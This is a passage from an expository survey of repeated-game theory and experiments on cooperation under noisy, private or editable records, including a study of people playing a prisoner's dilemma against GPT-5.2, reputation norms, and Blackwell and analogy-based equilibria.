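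If g is 1 or more, cooperation requires some players who cooperate even with defectors. Under Clark and colleagues' rule, players start doing this just before their count would put them in permanent bad standing, when they have the most to lose. Defectors can exploit them, but the cooperators' counts rise more slowly, so fewer players end up in bad standing. Everyone else then meets fewer defectors and defects less often.

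The restriction g < l is unnecessary if the record also shows what the partner did. Defection against a cooperator can then count as cheating without mutual defection counting too. Players who cheat go into bad standing and return to good standing after a set number of mutual defections. When players live long and errors are rare, this rule sustains almost full cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, including the running example. The record can leave out the partner's own record and earlier partners.

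Clark and colleagues mention online platforms as examples. An eBay rating describes how one party behaved but not who the other party was. On Airbnb, users can also look up the feedback a person gave earlier partners, which helps them tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one.

Letting players walk away can replace the extra information. If leaving gives both players a payoff of zero, nobody is tempted to leave a cooperative partner. Players can then avoid those in bad standing without looking like cheats, and a record of each player's own actions is again enough to sustain cooperation.

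### When observers disagree

All these thresholds assume that everybody reads the same record. Clark and colleagues expect little to change if observers form different opinions, as long as partners learn each other's opinions before they act. They leave open what happens if opinions stay private.

Private opinions cause the most trouble for norms that make a donor's reputation depend on the recipient's. One such norm is stern judging, which emerged in an evolutionary model in *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006). Under this norm, a donor earns a good reputation by helping a good person or refusing a bad one, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. Two observers who disagree about the recipient will therefore disagree about the donor too, even when both see the act correctly.

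Suppose two observers start in full agreement, watch the same acts, and each misread an act 10 percent of the time. Exactly one of them is wrong in 18 percent of cases. If they agree about a recipient with probability a, they agree about the donor with probability 0.82a + 0.18(1 − a). Agreement therefore falls from 100 percent to 82, then 70, then 63, and eventually approaches 50. An error rate of 1 percent leads to the same limit, but more slowly. At 50 percent, the observers agree no more often than they would by chance. Whatever a donor does looks right to half the observers, so she has no reason to help anyone.

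Christian Hilbe and colleagues studied this problem in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018). According to IST Austria, where most of them worked, strategies that had succeeded in earlier models did not sustain cooperation when information was incomplete and people made mistakes, and in most cases did not evolve at all.

Observers can reduce the damage by basing each reputation on more than one act. Schmid and colleagues (2023) studied graded scores with a threshold, and Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024) studied observers who judge from several observations. A simple calculation, not taken from either model, shows why both ideas can help. It assumes that everyone uses stern judging, and that each observer sees a different sample of acts and misreads 10 percent of them. The table gives the long-run share of observers who consider a person good, for someone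 who follows the norm and for someone who always refuses to help.

| Who counts as good | Follows the norm | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| One act seen, and it looks right | 50% | 50% |
| Two acts seen, and both look right | 31% | 42% |
| Two acts seen, and at least one looks right | 98% | 21% |
| Ten acts seen, and at least one looks right | almost 100% | 65% |
| Score of 1 or more on a scale from 0 to 2 | 98% | 13% |

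In the last row, each act that looks right raises the score by one and each act that looks wrong lowers it by one, within the limits of the scale.

Judging someone on two acts instead of one helps only if the observer is lenient. When observers require both acts to be good, small disagreements grow, and people who always refuse to help end up with better reputations than people who follow the norm. If observers forgive one bad act out of two, almost everybody stays in good standing, so observers rarely disagree about recipients and most of the remaining errors come from misreading an act.

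A threshold that is too lenient can also make permanent refusal better than following the norm, because refusers receive more help. When one good act in two is enough, following the norm is better if the benefit of help is more than about 1.3 times its cost. When one in ten is enough, the benefit must be about 2.9 times the cost.

The two-act rule also has an upper limit, a benefit of about 5.4 times the cost. Someone who helps everybody has a slightly better reputation than someone who refuses the few people they consider bad. Above the limit, that advantage outweighs the cost of the extra help, and players stop refusing anyone. The rule therefore resists both permanent refusers and unconditional helpers only between the lower and upper limits.

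### Larger groups and bad types

Contagion is harder to sustain in a larger group because a defection takes longer to come back to the player who started it. Camera and Gioffré's minimum δ therefore rises from 0.81 with four players to 0.92 with 32. For any given δ, a large enough group can't cooperate this way.

People who always defect cause a separate problem. Under plain contagion, a single one is enough to end cooperation for everyone. If each member has a 1 percent chance of being one, a group of 32 has a 72 percent chance of having none, but a group of 300 has only a 5 percent chance. A more tolerant rule can absorb some of them, but its designers need to know roughly how many to expect. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved an anti-folk theorem, a result that rules out most cooperation, for finite groups in which players don't know how many of the others are committed to a fixed way of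 playing.

A small share of players who always defect can also help sustain cooperation, if players see some of a stranger's past. In Heller and Mohlin (2018), cited by Clark and colleagues, players are completely patient and see a few of each partner's past actions. Because some players always defect, a past defection suggests that the partner will defect again. If g < l, players then have good reason to defect on that partner, and cooperation among the rest can be stable.

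### Records that players can edit

Thresholds on recorded conduct fail if players can erase parts of their records. In the published version of Pei (2025), players can erase signals before they meet their next partner, as when a restaurant pays customers to delete bad reviews. Partners can't see what a player has erased or how long the player has been active. Pei proves that players with sufficiently long lives almost never cooperate, however good the signals are.

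A player who can erase the latest signal can always keep the current record, so the value of the player's future never falls. Since the player can't be punished with a lower future value, each act of cooperation must raise that value enough to make up for the payoff the player gives up by cooperating. But the value has an upper limit, so it can rise by that much only a limited number of times, after which the player has nothing left to gain from cooperating and defects.

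Pei separates two reasons for discounting, impatience and the chance of leaving the game. With the running example's payoffs and an impatience factor of 0.9, the proof implies that a long-lived player cooperates in at most about 33 periods on average. Players who live for 100 periods on average cooperate at most 30 percent of the time, and those who live for 1,000 periods at most 3.3 percent. The cooperative share of a life shrinks as lives get longer, whereas in most repeated games longer lives make cooperation easier by raising the effective discount factor.

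Adding signals causes the opposite problem. If a player can add any signals at any time, they can create now any record that would be valuable later, so their future value can never rise. Only the fear of losing value can then motivate cooperation. Because signals are noisy, honest players also lose value, and eventually they have too little left for that fear to keep them cooperating.

Some cooperation is possible at intermediate lifespans. When players can erase signals and g > l, Pei constructs an equilibrium in which players who have cooperated at least once become seniors. Seniors defect on everyone. Juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other, because they hope to become seniors. If lives are too long, there are too many seniors and too few juniors to cooperate with them, so becoming a senior is less appealing.

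This reverses the condition that Clark and colleagues found. A large l supports their threshold by making players willing to punish, but it makes juniors unwilling to serve seniors. When players can erase signals and g < l, Pei finds no cooperation at any lifespan in equilibria that survive small private variations in payoffs. So the advice to a community depends on whether its records are tamper-proof. Real records often aren't. Pei cites a finding that only 0.07 percent of eBay reviews were negative, although a survey found many more dissatisfied buyers.

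### Reputations for being a certain type

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) showed that a reputation for being a certain type fades under noisy monitoring. In the earlier example of a firm that might be committed to high effort, customers eventually learn whether the firm is committed or ordinary, if enough signals would reveal its effort.

Customers eventually find out that the firm is ordinary. If they never did, its signals would have to look almost the same as the committed type's, so it would have to make high effort almost all the time. Customers would come to expect high effort whatever the latest signal was, and one bad signal would hardly change their minds. The firm would then lose little by slackening, so it would slacken, and its signals would reveal that it was ordinary.

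Customers can take a long time to learn a firm's type. Suppose high effort produces a good signal 90 percent of the time and low effort 10 percent, and the ordinary firm exerts low effort in one period out of 20. Its signals are then good 86 percent of the time instead of 90. Customers who start with equal odds on the two types need about 570 periods on average to become 99 percent sure that the firm is ordinary. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 would hardly care about losing its reputation so far in the future, so reputation can give it a reason to exert high effort for most of the future that matters to it.

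## What do people and AI agents do in experiments?

In laboratory experiments on repeated games, people earn money according to their payoffs, and after every period the game continues with a fixed probability, which serves as δ. When a game ends, the players play again with new partners, which lets them learn from experience.

### Payoffs as public noise rises

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, had 240 students play a prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.9. On the scale used here, g was 1/3 and l was 1/9, so players gave up little by cooperating. After each period both players saw the same noisy number, which averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had. Different students played at different noise levels. One control group saw no signal. Another saw every choice but changed partners each period,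 which rules out cooperation in equilibrium.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Best symmetric equilibrium payoff | Average payoff in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 5.7 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 14.1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal | 0 | 0.27 |
| No noise, new partner each period | 0 | 0.42 |

The middle column follows from the earlier formula for public signals, 1 − g/(π/ε − 1). With the kind of noise in this experiment, every trigger at or below 18 has the same ratio of detections to false alarms. That ratio is 7.4 at the lowest positive noise level, 1.6 at the next and 1.2 at the highest. At 1.2 the formula gives a negative number, so cooperation is not an equilibrium.

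Payoffs fell as noise rose, as the theory predicts, but much less steeply. People earned less than the best equilibrium payoff when noise was low and more when it was high. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that mistakes explain part of this, because a mistake during cooperation sets off punishment, while one during mutual defection adds some cooperation. The payoffs also seem to have encouraged cooperation regardless of what the theory predicts, since even the students who changed partners every period earned 0.42.

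Players acted more as the theory predicts as they gained experience. Cooperation rose from game to game at the three lower noise levels, where it can be an equilibrium, and fell in the other groups. By the last game, 85 percent of players at those three levels started by cooperating, compared with 41 percent in the other groups.

Aoyagi and Fréchette also estimated what made people stop cooperating. At three of the four noise levels, a rule with a single threshold fitted as well as more complicated ones. Under this rule, a player cooperates if the latest signal is above the threshold and defects otherwise. When there was noise, signals from two periods earlier had no detectable effect. These players therefore used a warning window of one period and stopped punishing after the first signal above the threshold. At the fourth noise level, a standard deviation of 5.7, people who had just defected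 out of turn needed a higher signal before they would cooperate. No single-threshold rule is an equilibrium at that level.

### The same game with public and private signals

In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) kept the payoffs fixed and varied only whether players saw past actions, noisy public signals of them or noisy private ones. People sustained cooperation in all three cases. Under both kinds of noise, they used more complex strategies and were more lenient (willing to let a first bad signal pass) than under perfect monitoring. The 2015 working paper of the same title adds that people with private signals were less forgiving (willing to return to cooperation after punishing) than people with public ones.

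A second experiment with private signals found much less cooperation. Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, had 458 participants in Konstanz play seven games each, with a continuation probability of 0.8. Every signal had a 10 percent chance of being wrong. On the usual scale, g was 1 and l was 2, so cooperating with a defector led to a large loss. The experiment combined perfect, public and private monitoring with three amounts of chat, with about 50 participants in each of the nine combinations. In the last three games, only 38 percent of participants without chat opened with cooperation under perfect monitoring, 28 percent under public monitoring and 43 percent under private monitoring. Overall cooperation without chat did not differ between the three types of monitoring.

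The risk of cooperating probably explains why the two experiments differ so much. Dvorak and Fehrler measure this risk as the probability of a partner playing grim trigger at which grim trigger earns a player as much as permanent defection. With private signals, this probability was 77 percent in their own experiment. In the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, it was 13 percent at low noise and 43 percent at high noise. Unlike the equilibrium condition for grim trigger, this measure depends on the loss l.

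### How researchers infer a strategy from choices

Experimenters see what a person chose, but not what the person would have done after other signals. The usual solution is a method that Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011. Researchers write down a menu of candidate strategies and assume that each person follows one of them, except for occasional slips with probability γ. If a person makes n choices and a strategy predicts m of them correctly, the probability of those choices under that strategy is

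(1 − γ)ᵐ γⁿ⁻ᵐ.

A computer then looks for the value of γ and the population shares of the strategies that make everyone's choices most likely.

Suppose a player cooperates twice, sees a first bad signal, defects once and then cooperates twice more after good signals. Tit-for-tat predicts all five choices, unconditional cooperation predicts four and grim trigger predicts three. If each choice has a γ = 0.05 chance of departing from the player's strategy, the probability of these five choices is 0.774 under tit-for-tat, 0.041 under unconditional cooperation and 0.002 under grim trigger. If all three strategies were equally common, the probability that this player uses tit-for-tat would be about 95 percent.

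That figure depends on which strategies are on the menu. Someone who ignores most bad signals at random, but happened to react to this one, would also count as a tit-for-tat player, because the menu contains nothing closer. Many studies use 20 strategies from Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), which include versions of grim trigger and tit-for-tat that wait for two or three bad periods in a row. None counts bad signals over a longer window. A player who followed the rule with k = 2 and W = 5 would be classified under a different strategy, so these estimates can't show whether people use review rules.

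Dvorak and Fehrler's results show how much estimates can depend on the menu of candidate strategies. In the 2018 version, everyone who had perfect monitoring and one chat before the game appeared to use the same probabilistic rule, which cooperates 75 percent of the time after the partner alone has defected. For the published version, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) added a rule that cooperates 50 percent of the time after a bad signal, and left out a step that had removed weakly supported strategies. They then estimated that 77 percent of these players used the new rule, 23 percent used grim trigger, and nobody used the original rule. In both versions, however, lenient or forgiving strategies became much more common when people could talk.

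Researchers can avoid the menu by reporting how often people cooperate after each combination of their own last action and the last signal. But these averages mix people who follow different rules. If half the players always defect, they will supply most of the observations that follow a defection, so the averages will make everyone look unforgiving.

### Leniency compared with the theory

Dvorak and Fehrler used a continuation probability of 0.8, the minimum at which a belief-free rule with one period of memory can work with their private signals. At that minimum, the only possible pattern of responses after the first period is the two-state rule described earlier. The next table compares this rule with what people did under private monitoring in the last three games.

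| Own last action and signal | Belief-free rule | No chat | One chat before the game | Chat every period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, good signal | 1 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Cooperated, bad signal | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Defected, good signal | 1 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Defected, bad signal | 0 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

Without chat, people were about as lenient as the rule requires but far less forgiving. The figure of 0.10 is low partly because about half the players never cooperated, by the published estimates. With chat in every period, people let almost three quarters of bad signals pass. If a partner ignored earlier periods and reacted to the last one as the average person in that group did, someone who otherwise always cooperated would gain 1 by defecting once and lose only about 0.6 later. Real partners may have reacted more strongly to a second or third bad signal,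 but these averages don't show that.

People also punished bad signals less often when the signals were noisier, whereas these rules require them to punish more often. A noisier signal deters defection less, so punishment must follow a bad signal more often. In the running example, players following the two-state rule punish about 7 percent of bad signals when the error rate is 1 percent, 10 percent when it is 10 percent and 19 percent when it is 20 percent. With Dvorak and Fehrler's payoffs, players following a comparable rule cooperate 75 percent of the time after a partner's defection under perfect monitoring and 50 percent of the time after a bad private signal. Among the participants who couldn't chat, the cooperation rate instead rose from 26 percent to 43 percent. Aoyagi and colleagues found a change in the same direction as these participants'.

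This behavior is understandable, because a bad signal that may be a mistake is weaker evidence against the partner than a defection that everyone saw. People seem to decide whether to punish by judging the evidence in each case. But how often they must punish depends on what it takes to deter the partner, and the strength of the evidence in a single case doesn't determine that.

The clearest example of excess leniency comes from the control group in the experiment by Bao and colleagues, where signals were independent. The experiment's 144 participants could chat before each game, and they played with a continuation probability of 0.8, g = l = 0.8 and public signals that were wrong 20 percent of the time. Grim trigger based on the control group's signals needs a continuation probability of 0.81, so it narrowly fails to be an equilibrium. The two-state rule is an equilibrium at these values,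 but it has to punish 71 percent of bad signals.

People in the control group punished only 21 percent of the time after a bad signal about only the partner. Even so, they cooperated in 79 percent of all periods in the last three games. An estimated 76 percent of them cooperated unconditionally. Permanent defection would have been very profitable against these players, but only 12 percent of people appeared to choose it.

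In the other group, signals always matched if both players had chosen the same action, so a mismatch proved that one of them had defected. People in this group who had cooperated and then saw a bad signal about only their partner cooperated again 33 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent in the control group. Better evidence led to more punishment, which helps explain why the matching signals did not increase cooperation.

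Aoyagi and Fréchette's estimates suggest that players were also lenient with public signals, though less so. At the lowest positive noise level, a player who always opened with cooperation was more likely than not to cooperate after any signal above about 15.4. By their formula, a single-threshold rule deters defection only if the threshold is at least 16.7. The players didn't apply their thresholds exactly, and even moderately low signals made them somewhat less cooperative, so deterrence may have fallen short by less than these two numbers suggest.

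A rule this lenient can last if few people exploit it. The theoretical limits on k assume that players defect whenever it would increase their payoff, but many participants didn't. Bao and colleagues suggest that talking before the game creates a connection between partners and makes social preferences more important. Their experiment can't test this, because both groups could talk.

### What talking changes

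In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, one two-minute chat before the game led almost everyone to start by cooperating. In the last three games, 92 to 98 percent of people did so, depending on the kind of monitoring. Most chats were about coordination, and the most common proposal was that both players should cooperate. Few people mentioned or agreed on a punishment.

Those agreements held up well only when people could see what their partners did. Over eleven periods, cooperation fell by 10 percentage points under perfect monitoring, 31 under public monitoring and 35 under private monitoring. When people could also chat for 40 seconds before every later period, cooperation didn't fall under perfect monitoring, and it fell by 8 points under public monitoring and by less than 1 under private monitoring. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) conclude that one conversation is enough when actions are visible,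 but that people need to keep talking when signals are noisy because they are also unsure what has happened.

When signals were private, people often told their partners what they had seen. After a period of unbroken cooperation, 64 percent of those who received a first bad signal mentioned it. Over all periods, about a third of bad signals led to a report. Reports of good signals were true 98 percent of the time, and reports of bad signals 86 percent.

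With independent signals like these, players have no strict incentive to report honestly. Most people who reported a signal told the truth anyway, although many kept quiet about bad ones. They were less honest about their own conduct. When their partner had received a bad signal, players who claimed to have cooperated were telling the truth 83 percent of the time if the signal was public, but only 61 percent if it was private.

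Under private monitoring, partners were more likely to cooperate after a bad signal if one of them said what they had seen or done. Dvorak and Fehrler's estimates imply that when nobody mentioned the signal and there was no small talk, both partners cooperated in the next period about 32 percent of the time. The figure was about 66 percent if the person who received the signal reported it, and about 84 percent if only the other partner spoke up and claimed to have cooperated. Talking may not explain all of this difference, since pairs who want to continue cooperating are also more likely to discuss a problem.

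Communication does not always increase cooperation. *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and Fudenberg, 2017) studied noisy repeated games in which people could send only a message about their intended action. Messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high and reduced it when they were lower. Dvorak and Fehrler's participants could write whatever they liked, and their payoffs allowed cooperative equilibria with honest reports. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether the freedom to write or the payoffs mattered more.

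### People playing GPT-5.2

The experiments by Aoyagi and colleagues, Dvorak and Fehrler, and Arechar and colleagues included noisy private signals, whereas the main recent experiment with an AI partner, Anwar and Georgalos's *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), had no noise. It used Dvorak and Fehrler's payoff numbers, seven games and continuation probability of 0.8, but let both players see every action. Without noise in the payoffs, g is about 0.54 and l about 1.31, so cooperation was also easier to sustain. The 234 participants played either another person or the December 2025 version of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. Those who played the model knew it was an AI, and it kept no memory between games.

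| Partner and chat | Periods in which both cooperated |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before the game | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, chat every period | 83% |
| Another person, chat every period | 69% |

One conversation was again enough when nobody could mistake a cooperator for a defector. The model's behavior explains little of the difference between the first two rows. It opened with cooperation in at least 89 percent of games with or without chat, while people without chat did so in only 50 to 65 percent. When cooperation with the model broke down, the person defected first in at least four out of five cases.

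The last two rows suggest that people cooperate at least as readily with an AI as with each other, once they can talk. This comparison is less well controlled, because people had 120 seconds for each chat with the model but 40 seconds for each chat with another person, and the two groups played at different universities. The gap also narrowed with experience, and in the last three games the difference in how often participants themselves cooperated was no longer statistically clear.

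An estimated 40 percent of people played tit-for-tat against another person, while none did against the model under the same chat rules. Against the model, 40 percent appeared to cooperate unconditionally, compared with 15 percent against a person. Anwar and Georgalos warn that these labels are uncertain. Unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all predict the same choices until somebody defects. With chat in every period, only 16 percent of the periods played against the model came after a defection, so these strategies would rarely have predicted different choices.

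The model punished defections more readily than people did. Without chat, it almost always retaliated after a defection, for 2.4 periods on average, and in about six cases out of ten it kept retaliating until the game ended. People often let a defection pass, and when they could chat with the model every period, they let one pass about two thirds of the time.

Anwar and Georgalos also checked whether players did what they said they would. Players who stated a rule of conditional cooperation followed it in 94 to 98 percent of cases. Threats were less reliable. When players could chat every period, they punished the other side's defection after only half of the 108 threats that could be checked. People wrote only about 14 of the roughly 560 messages containing a threat in that group, and GPT-5.2 wrote the rest, so the result mostly describes the model, although Anwar and Georgalos interpret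 it as people bluffing.

Anwar and Georgalos review studies of earlier models that found a similar mix of cooperation and harshness. Two copies of GPT-3.5 cooperated with each other at high rates, but the continuation probability and the reward for cooperating hardly affected their choices. GPT-4 tended not to resume cooperating after even a single defection, and it also did not respond to the continuation probability.

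Tit-for-tat was the most common estimated strategy for GPT-5.2 in every group, and without chat it accounted for 90 percent of the model's play. Tit-for-tat works well when every observed defection is real, but not when private signals are noisy. People become more lenient when their signals are noisy, but this experiment had no noise, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 would do the same.

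## How should the bounds be read?

Even for selfish players, the claim that a norm is self-enforcing "only when" its threshold and window lie within limits applies to just one family of rules. The limits don't determine which rule a group will adopt, and they change with what the players know and how they reason.

### Other rules can work where a threshold rule fails

In the running example, no window works with k = 3, and if δ falls to 0.8, none works with k = 2 either. The partners can still cooperate under the two-state rule, in which each player decides by a private lottery whether to punish a bad signal, without keeping a count. They earn 0.925 each under this rule at any δ of at least 0.47. At δ = 0.8, they punish about 22 percent of bad signals.

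A threshold of three fails because the review leads to either full punishment or none, so a single defection rarely changes the outcome. Under the two-state rule, every bad signal lowers the partner's expected future payoff by the same small amount, however many came before it, so each defection carries a penalty.

Compte and Postlewaite's lower limit on the loss from being exploited is also specific to their rule. With g = l = 0.3, their Normal and Upset moods can't sustain cooperation in the main example, but the two-state rule can, and it yields 0.96.

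A few limits hold for every rule. Even partners who see each other's choices perfectly can't sustain permanent mutual cooperation when δ is below 0.375, and Awaya and Krishna's ceiling on payoffs applies to every strategy available to players who don't talk. These limits are much looser than those on k and W. A group that fails only the limits on k and W may need a different kind of rule, and the folk theorems guarantee that one exists if the signals meet the theorems' conditions and the players are patient enough.

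### Bad norms pass the same tests

A rule that satisfies the bounds can last once everyone expects everyone else to follow it, but a group may never come to expect that. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor and signals. If two partners start there, neither can gain by cooperating while the other keeps defecting.

Players may also be unable to work out an equilibrium that exists. In *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2008) showed that no fast algorithm can find even an approximate Nash equilibrium in every three-player repeated game, unless computer scientists are wrong in believing that a large class of problems is hard. This is a worst-case result. In the prisoner's dilemma, one equilibrium is easy to find, but nobody cooperates in it.

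An outsider cannot easily tell from a group's behaviour whether it is in equilibrium. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, found that subgame-perfect equilibrium puts virtually no restrictions on what players do over a finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game.

A norm can also satisfy the limits without doing any good. Suppose membership of a club is worth 1.6 a month, but the club requires a pointless monthly ritual that lowers a member's payoff by 0.6. An observer misjudges who has performed it at the usual error rates, and the club expels anyone with too many bad reports. A member gets 1 a month for performing the ritual and 1.6 for skipping it, the same payoffs as the partner under review. A threshold of two with a window of two to seven months therefore sustains the ritual too.

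*Hell is game theory folk theorems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more extreme example. A hundred prisoners each set a dial between 30 and 100, and the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials. Everyone would prefer 30. The norm is to set 99, and if anybody goes lower, everyone sets 100 in the next round. A prisoner who sets 30 for one round lowers the temperature by 0.69 degrees, but the next round is one degree hotter than usual. A prisoner who is patient enough is therefore worse off deviating alone.

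A sufficiently patient prisoner will turn a dial up to 100 to punish someone who cooled the room, because the punishment lasts one round and any refusal to join in brings another. Refusing gains 0.7 degrees now and costs one degree in the next round, so the norm passes the one-shot deviation test when δ is at least 0.7. Several readers objected that nobody would join in. They would be right if the punishment were permanent, because a prisoner who refused would then have nothing more to lose.

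Other objections are stronger. If two prisoners keep their dials at 30, the temperature is 98.6 even while the other 98 punish them, so both are better off than under the norm. One commenter proposed using strong Nash equilibrium, in which neither a single player nor a group acting together can gain by deviating. Another pointed out that similar equilibria exist for every temperature from 30 to 99.3, so the theory hardly predicts anything here.

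*Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, a reply to the post, shows that a single stubborn prisoner can also destroy the norm. If one dial stays at 30 forever, the norm requires the others to set 100 in every round, whatever they do. Deviating then brings no further punishment, so each of them does better by choosing 30. The reply repairs the norm by making it less severe. For example, the prisoners could start at 89 and raise the target by one degree for each person who deviated in the last round. Ten stubborn people would bring the target to 99, and an eleventh deviator would still raise it. A moderately bad norm can be more robust than a terrible one because it leaves room for further punishment.

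Some real norms have this structure. A commenter on the original post mentions honour killings, which parents carry out partly because they expect their community to punish them if they don't.

### Players who don't know δ exactly

All the calculations so far assume that the players know the discount factor. In practice, partners rarely know how long their relationship will last, and the members of a firm or a political party may differ in patience. Cavounidis and colleagues therefore study Blackwell equilibria, in which one set of strategies must be optimal at every discount factor above some level. They are named after David Blackwell, who applied the same standard to one-person decisions in 1962.

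An ordinary folk theorem provides suitable strategies for each δ above a critical value, but they can vary with δ, so those for 0.95 may fail at 0.96. This hardly matters in the prisoner's dilemma when players see each other's actions, because grim trigger gives a player a strict reason to cooperate at any δ above 0.375. The players need to know only that δ exceeds that value.

With private signals the result is very different. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that permanent repetition of the one-shot equilibrium is the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome if three conditions hold:

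- Given the players' actions, their signals are independent.
- Every signal has a positive probability after every combination of actions.
- Players can't randomise in any way that leaves everyone who does so indifferent, in that period's payoffs alone, between the actions they mix.

The prisoner's dilemma meets the third condition because defecting always gives a higher payoff in the current period. The running example also meets the other two conditions, so permanent defection is its only equilibrium.

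For the proof, take the first period in which a player randomises or reacts to a private signal. As in Matsushima's theorem, a player's own signals up to then reveal nothing about what the others have seen. A player who nevertheless acts differently after different signals must find the two actions equally good, and so must a player who randomises. In a Blackwell equilibrium this indifference has to hold over a whole range of discount factors. The difference in payoff between the two actions has the form

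d₀ + d₁δ + d₂δ² + …,

where d₀ is the difference today, d₁ the difference next period, and so on. Such a sum can be zero throughout a range of δ only if every term is zero, including d₀. But in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always costs something today. Nobody can therefore randomise or react to signals, and without such reactions everyone defects.

The two-state rule shows how the indifference fails. Suppose Ben cooperates and punishes 9.8 percent of bad signals, the right share for δ = 0.9. If Ann works hard today instead of coasting, and works hard from then on, she gives up 0.6 now and gains

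0.125 × (δ + 0.902δ² + 0.902²δ³ + …)

later, because Ben is more likely to keep cooperating. The later gain equals 0.6 at δ = 0.9, but at δ = 0.85 it is only 0.46, so she would rather coast.

None of this contradicts Matsushima's folk theorem for the same kind of signals, because his players can adjust their strategies to the exact discount factor δ. Together, the two results show that cooperation with independent private signals requires players to be patient and to know exactly how patient they are.

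The limits on k and W are less sensitive to δ because they concern the partner under review, who can have strict incentives. With k = 2 and W = 5, cooperating is the partner's best choice whenever δ is about 0.85 or higher. The difficulty is making the observer willing to exclude someone based on a private count.

The third condition also matters. Cavounidis and colleagues give an example based on hawk-dove, a game in which two doves earn 4 each, a hawk earns 5 against a dove and leaves it 1, and two hawks earn nothing. When the game is played once, it has an equilibrium in which each player plays hawk half the time and is indifferent between hawk and dove. In the repeated game, the players can therefore both play dove in odd periods and use even periods to punish. They react to their signals so that each still plays hawk half the time on average in even periods if nobody has deviated. This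 works at every δ from 0.75 upward. (The paper gives 18/23, or 0.78, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.) Cavounidis and colleagues leave open what happens if small random shocks to payoffs break the players' indifference.

Players may also be unsure of the payoffs. *Dynamic Incentives in Incompletely Specified Environments* (2026) studies repeated interactions in which nobody knows which game will come next, and requires strategies to be an equilibrium for every possible sequence of games. It adapts the usual methods to cases where one long-lived player faces a series of short-lived ones and everyone sees a public lottery, so it doesn't cover two long-term partners like Ann and Ben.

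### Players who learn from a coarse record

An equilibrium also assumes that players predict each other's behaviour correctly. Jehiel's survey *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (2026) calls it implausible that people could do this by introspection alone. They could learn from experience, but there are far more possible histories than anyone can gather data on, so they have to group similar ones.

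Jehiel and Samuelson build a model of cooperation on this idea, with the same payoffs as the running example (g = l). Before playing, Ann looks at a record of other people's games, which shows their actions but not their private signals. She sorts the histories into "clean" ones, in which nobody has defected, and "dirty" ones, in which somebody has. She finds how often people cooperated after clean histories (a share p) and after dirty ones (a share q), and expects Ben to cooperate at the same rates. Some games in the record were likely to end soon, so their players always defected, but the record doesn't show which games these were.

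Ann starts her own game certain that the history is clean. Her belief falls after bad signals, and because p is below 1, it can also drift down without them. Once it drops below a critical level, she defects. From then on she knows that the history is dirty and thinks nothing she does can change Ben's behaviour, so she defects forever.

Suppose she considers cooperating for one more period before she starts to defect. Waiting costs her g now. With probability p, Ben cooperates too and the history is still clean next period, when he is more likely to cooperate by p − q. His cooperation is worth 1 + g to her, so waiting is worthwhile at the start if

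δp(p − q) ≥ g/(1 + g).

If p = 1 and q = 0, this is the condition for grim trigger. Jehiel and Samuelson show that an equilibrium with some cooperation exists exactly when the inequality holds. But p and q have to match the record that such play would generate, so they also look for conditions on the underlying numbers. Let λ be the share of long games in the record. Each of the following is sufficient, though not necessary:

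| Condition on g | What else is needed | Highest g it can ever cover |
|---|---|---|
| g < δλ²/(4 − δλ²) | Sufficiently accurate signals | 1/3 |
| g < λ²/(4 − λ²) | Sufficiently patient players | 1/3 |
| g < δ/(2 − δ) | Sufficiently few short games | 1 |

The running example has g = 0.6, so only the last row covers it. At δ = 0.9 that row allows g up to 0.82. If δ also exceeds 2g/(1 + g), which is 0.75 here, there are equilibria whose payoffs approach 1 as short games become rare, even if the signals are very noisy.

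Cooperation is possible in this model even when the signals are no more informative than coin tosses. If short games last one month, nine games in ten are long, and δ = 0.9, there is an equilibrium in which both partners work hard for seven months and coast from the eighth. The record of such games gives p = 0.90 and q = 0. Ann's belief that the history is clean falls by about a tenth each month, from 0.53 in the seventh month to 0.47 in the eighth, which is below the critical level of 0.52. In another equilibrium they cooperate for 77 months, although the average long game lasts only ten.

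Under the standard theory, both would defect from the start, since neither can see anything the other does. Ann cooperates because she misreads the record. She sees that people defect when they are in a dirty history, and concludes that her own defection would make Ben defect. In fact, both players in those games had switched at the same time, each for their own reasons. Jehiel and Samuelson compare this with the students in Aoyagi and Fréchette's experiment who saw no signals and still cooperated 31 percent of the time. The match is imperfect because cooperation in the experiment did not fade as a game went on.

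One might expect players who sort the past more finely to cooperate more easily. Jehiel and Samuelson try three groups, in which Ann distinguishes whether Ben himself has already defected. A partner who has not defected, but whose opponent has, is "exposed", and q now measures how often exposed players cooperate. The condition becomes

δp(p − q)/(1 − δq) ≥ g/(1 + g),

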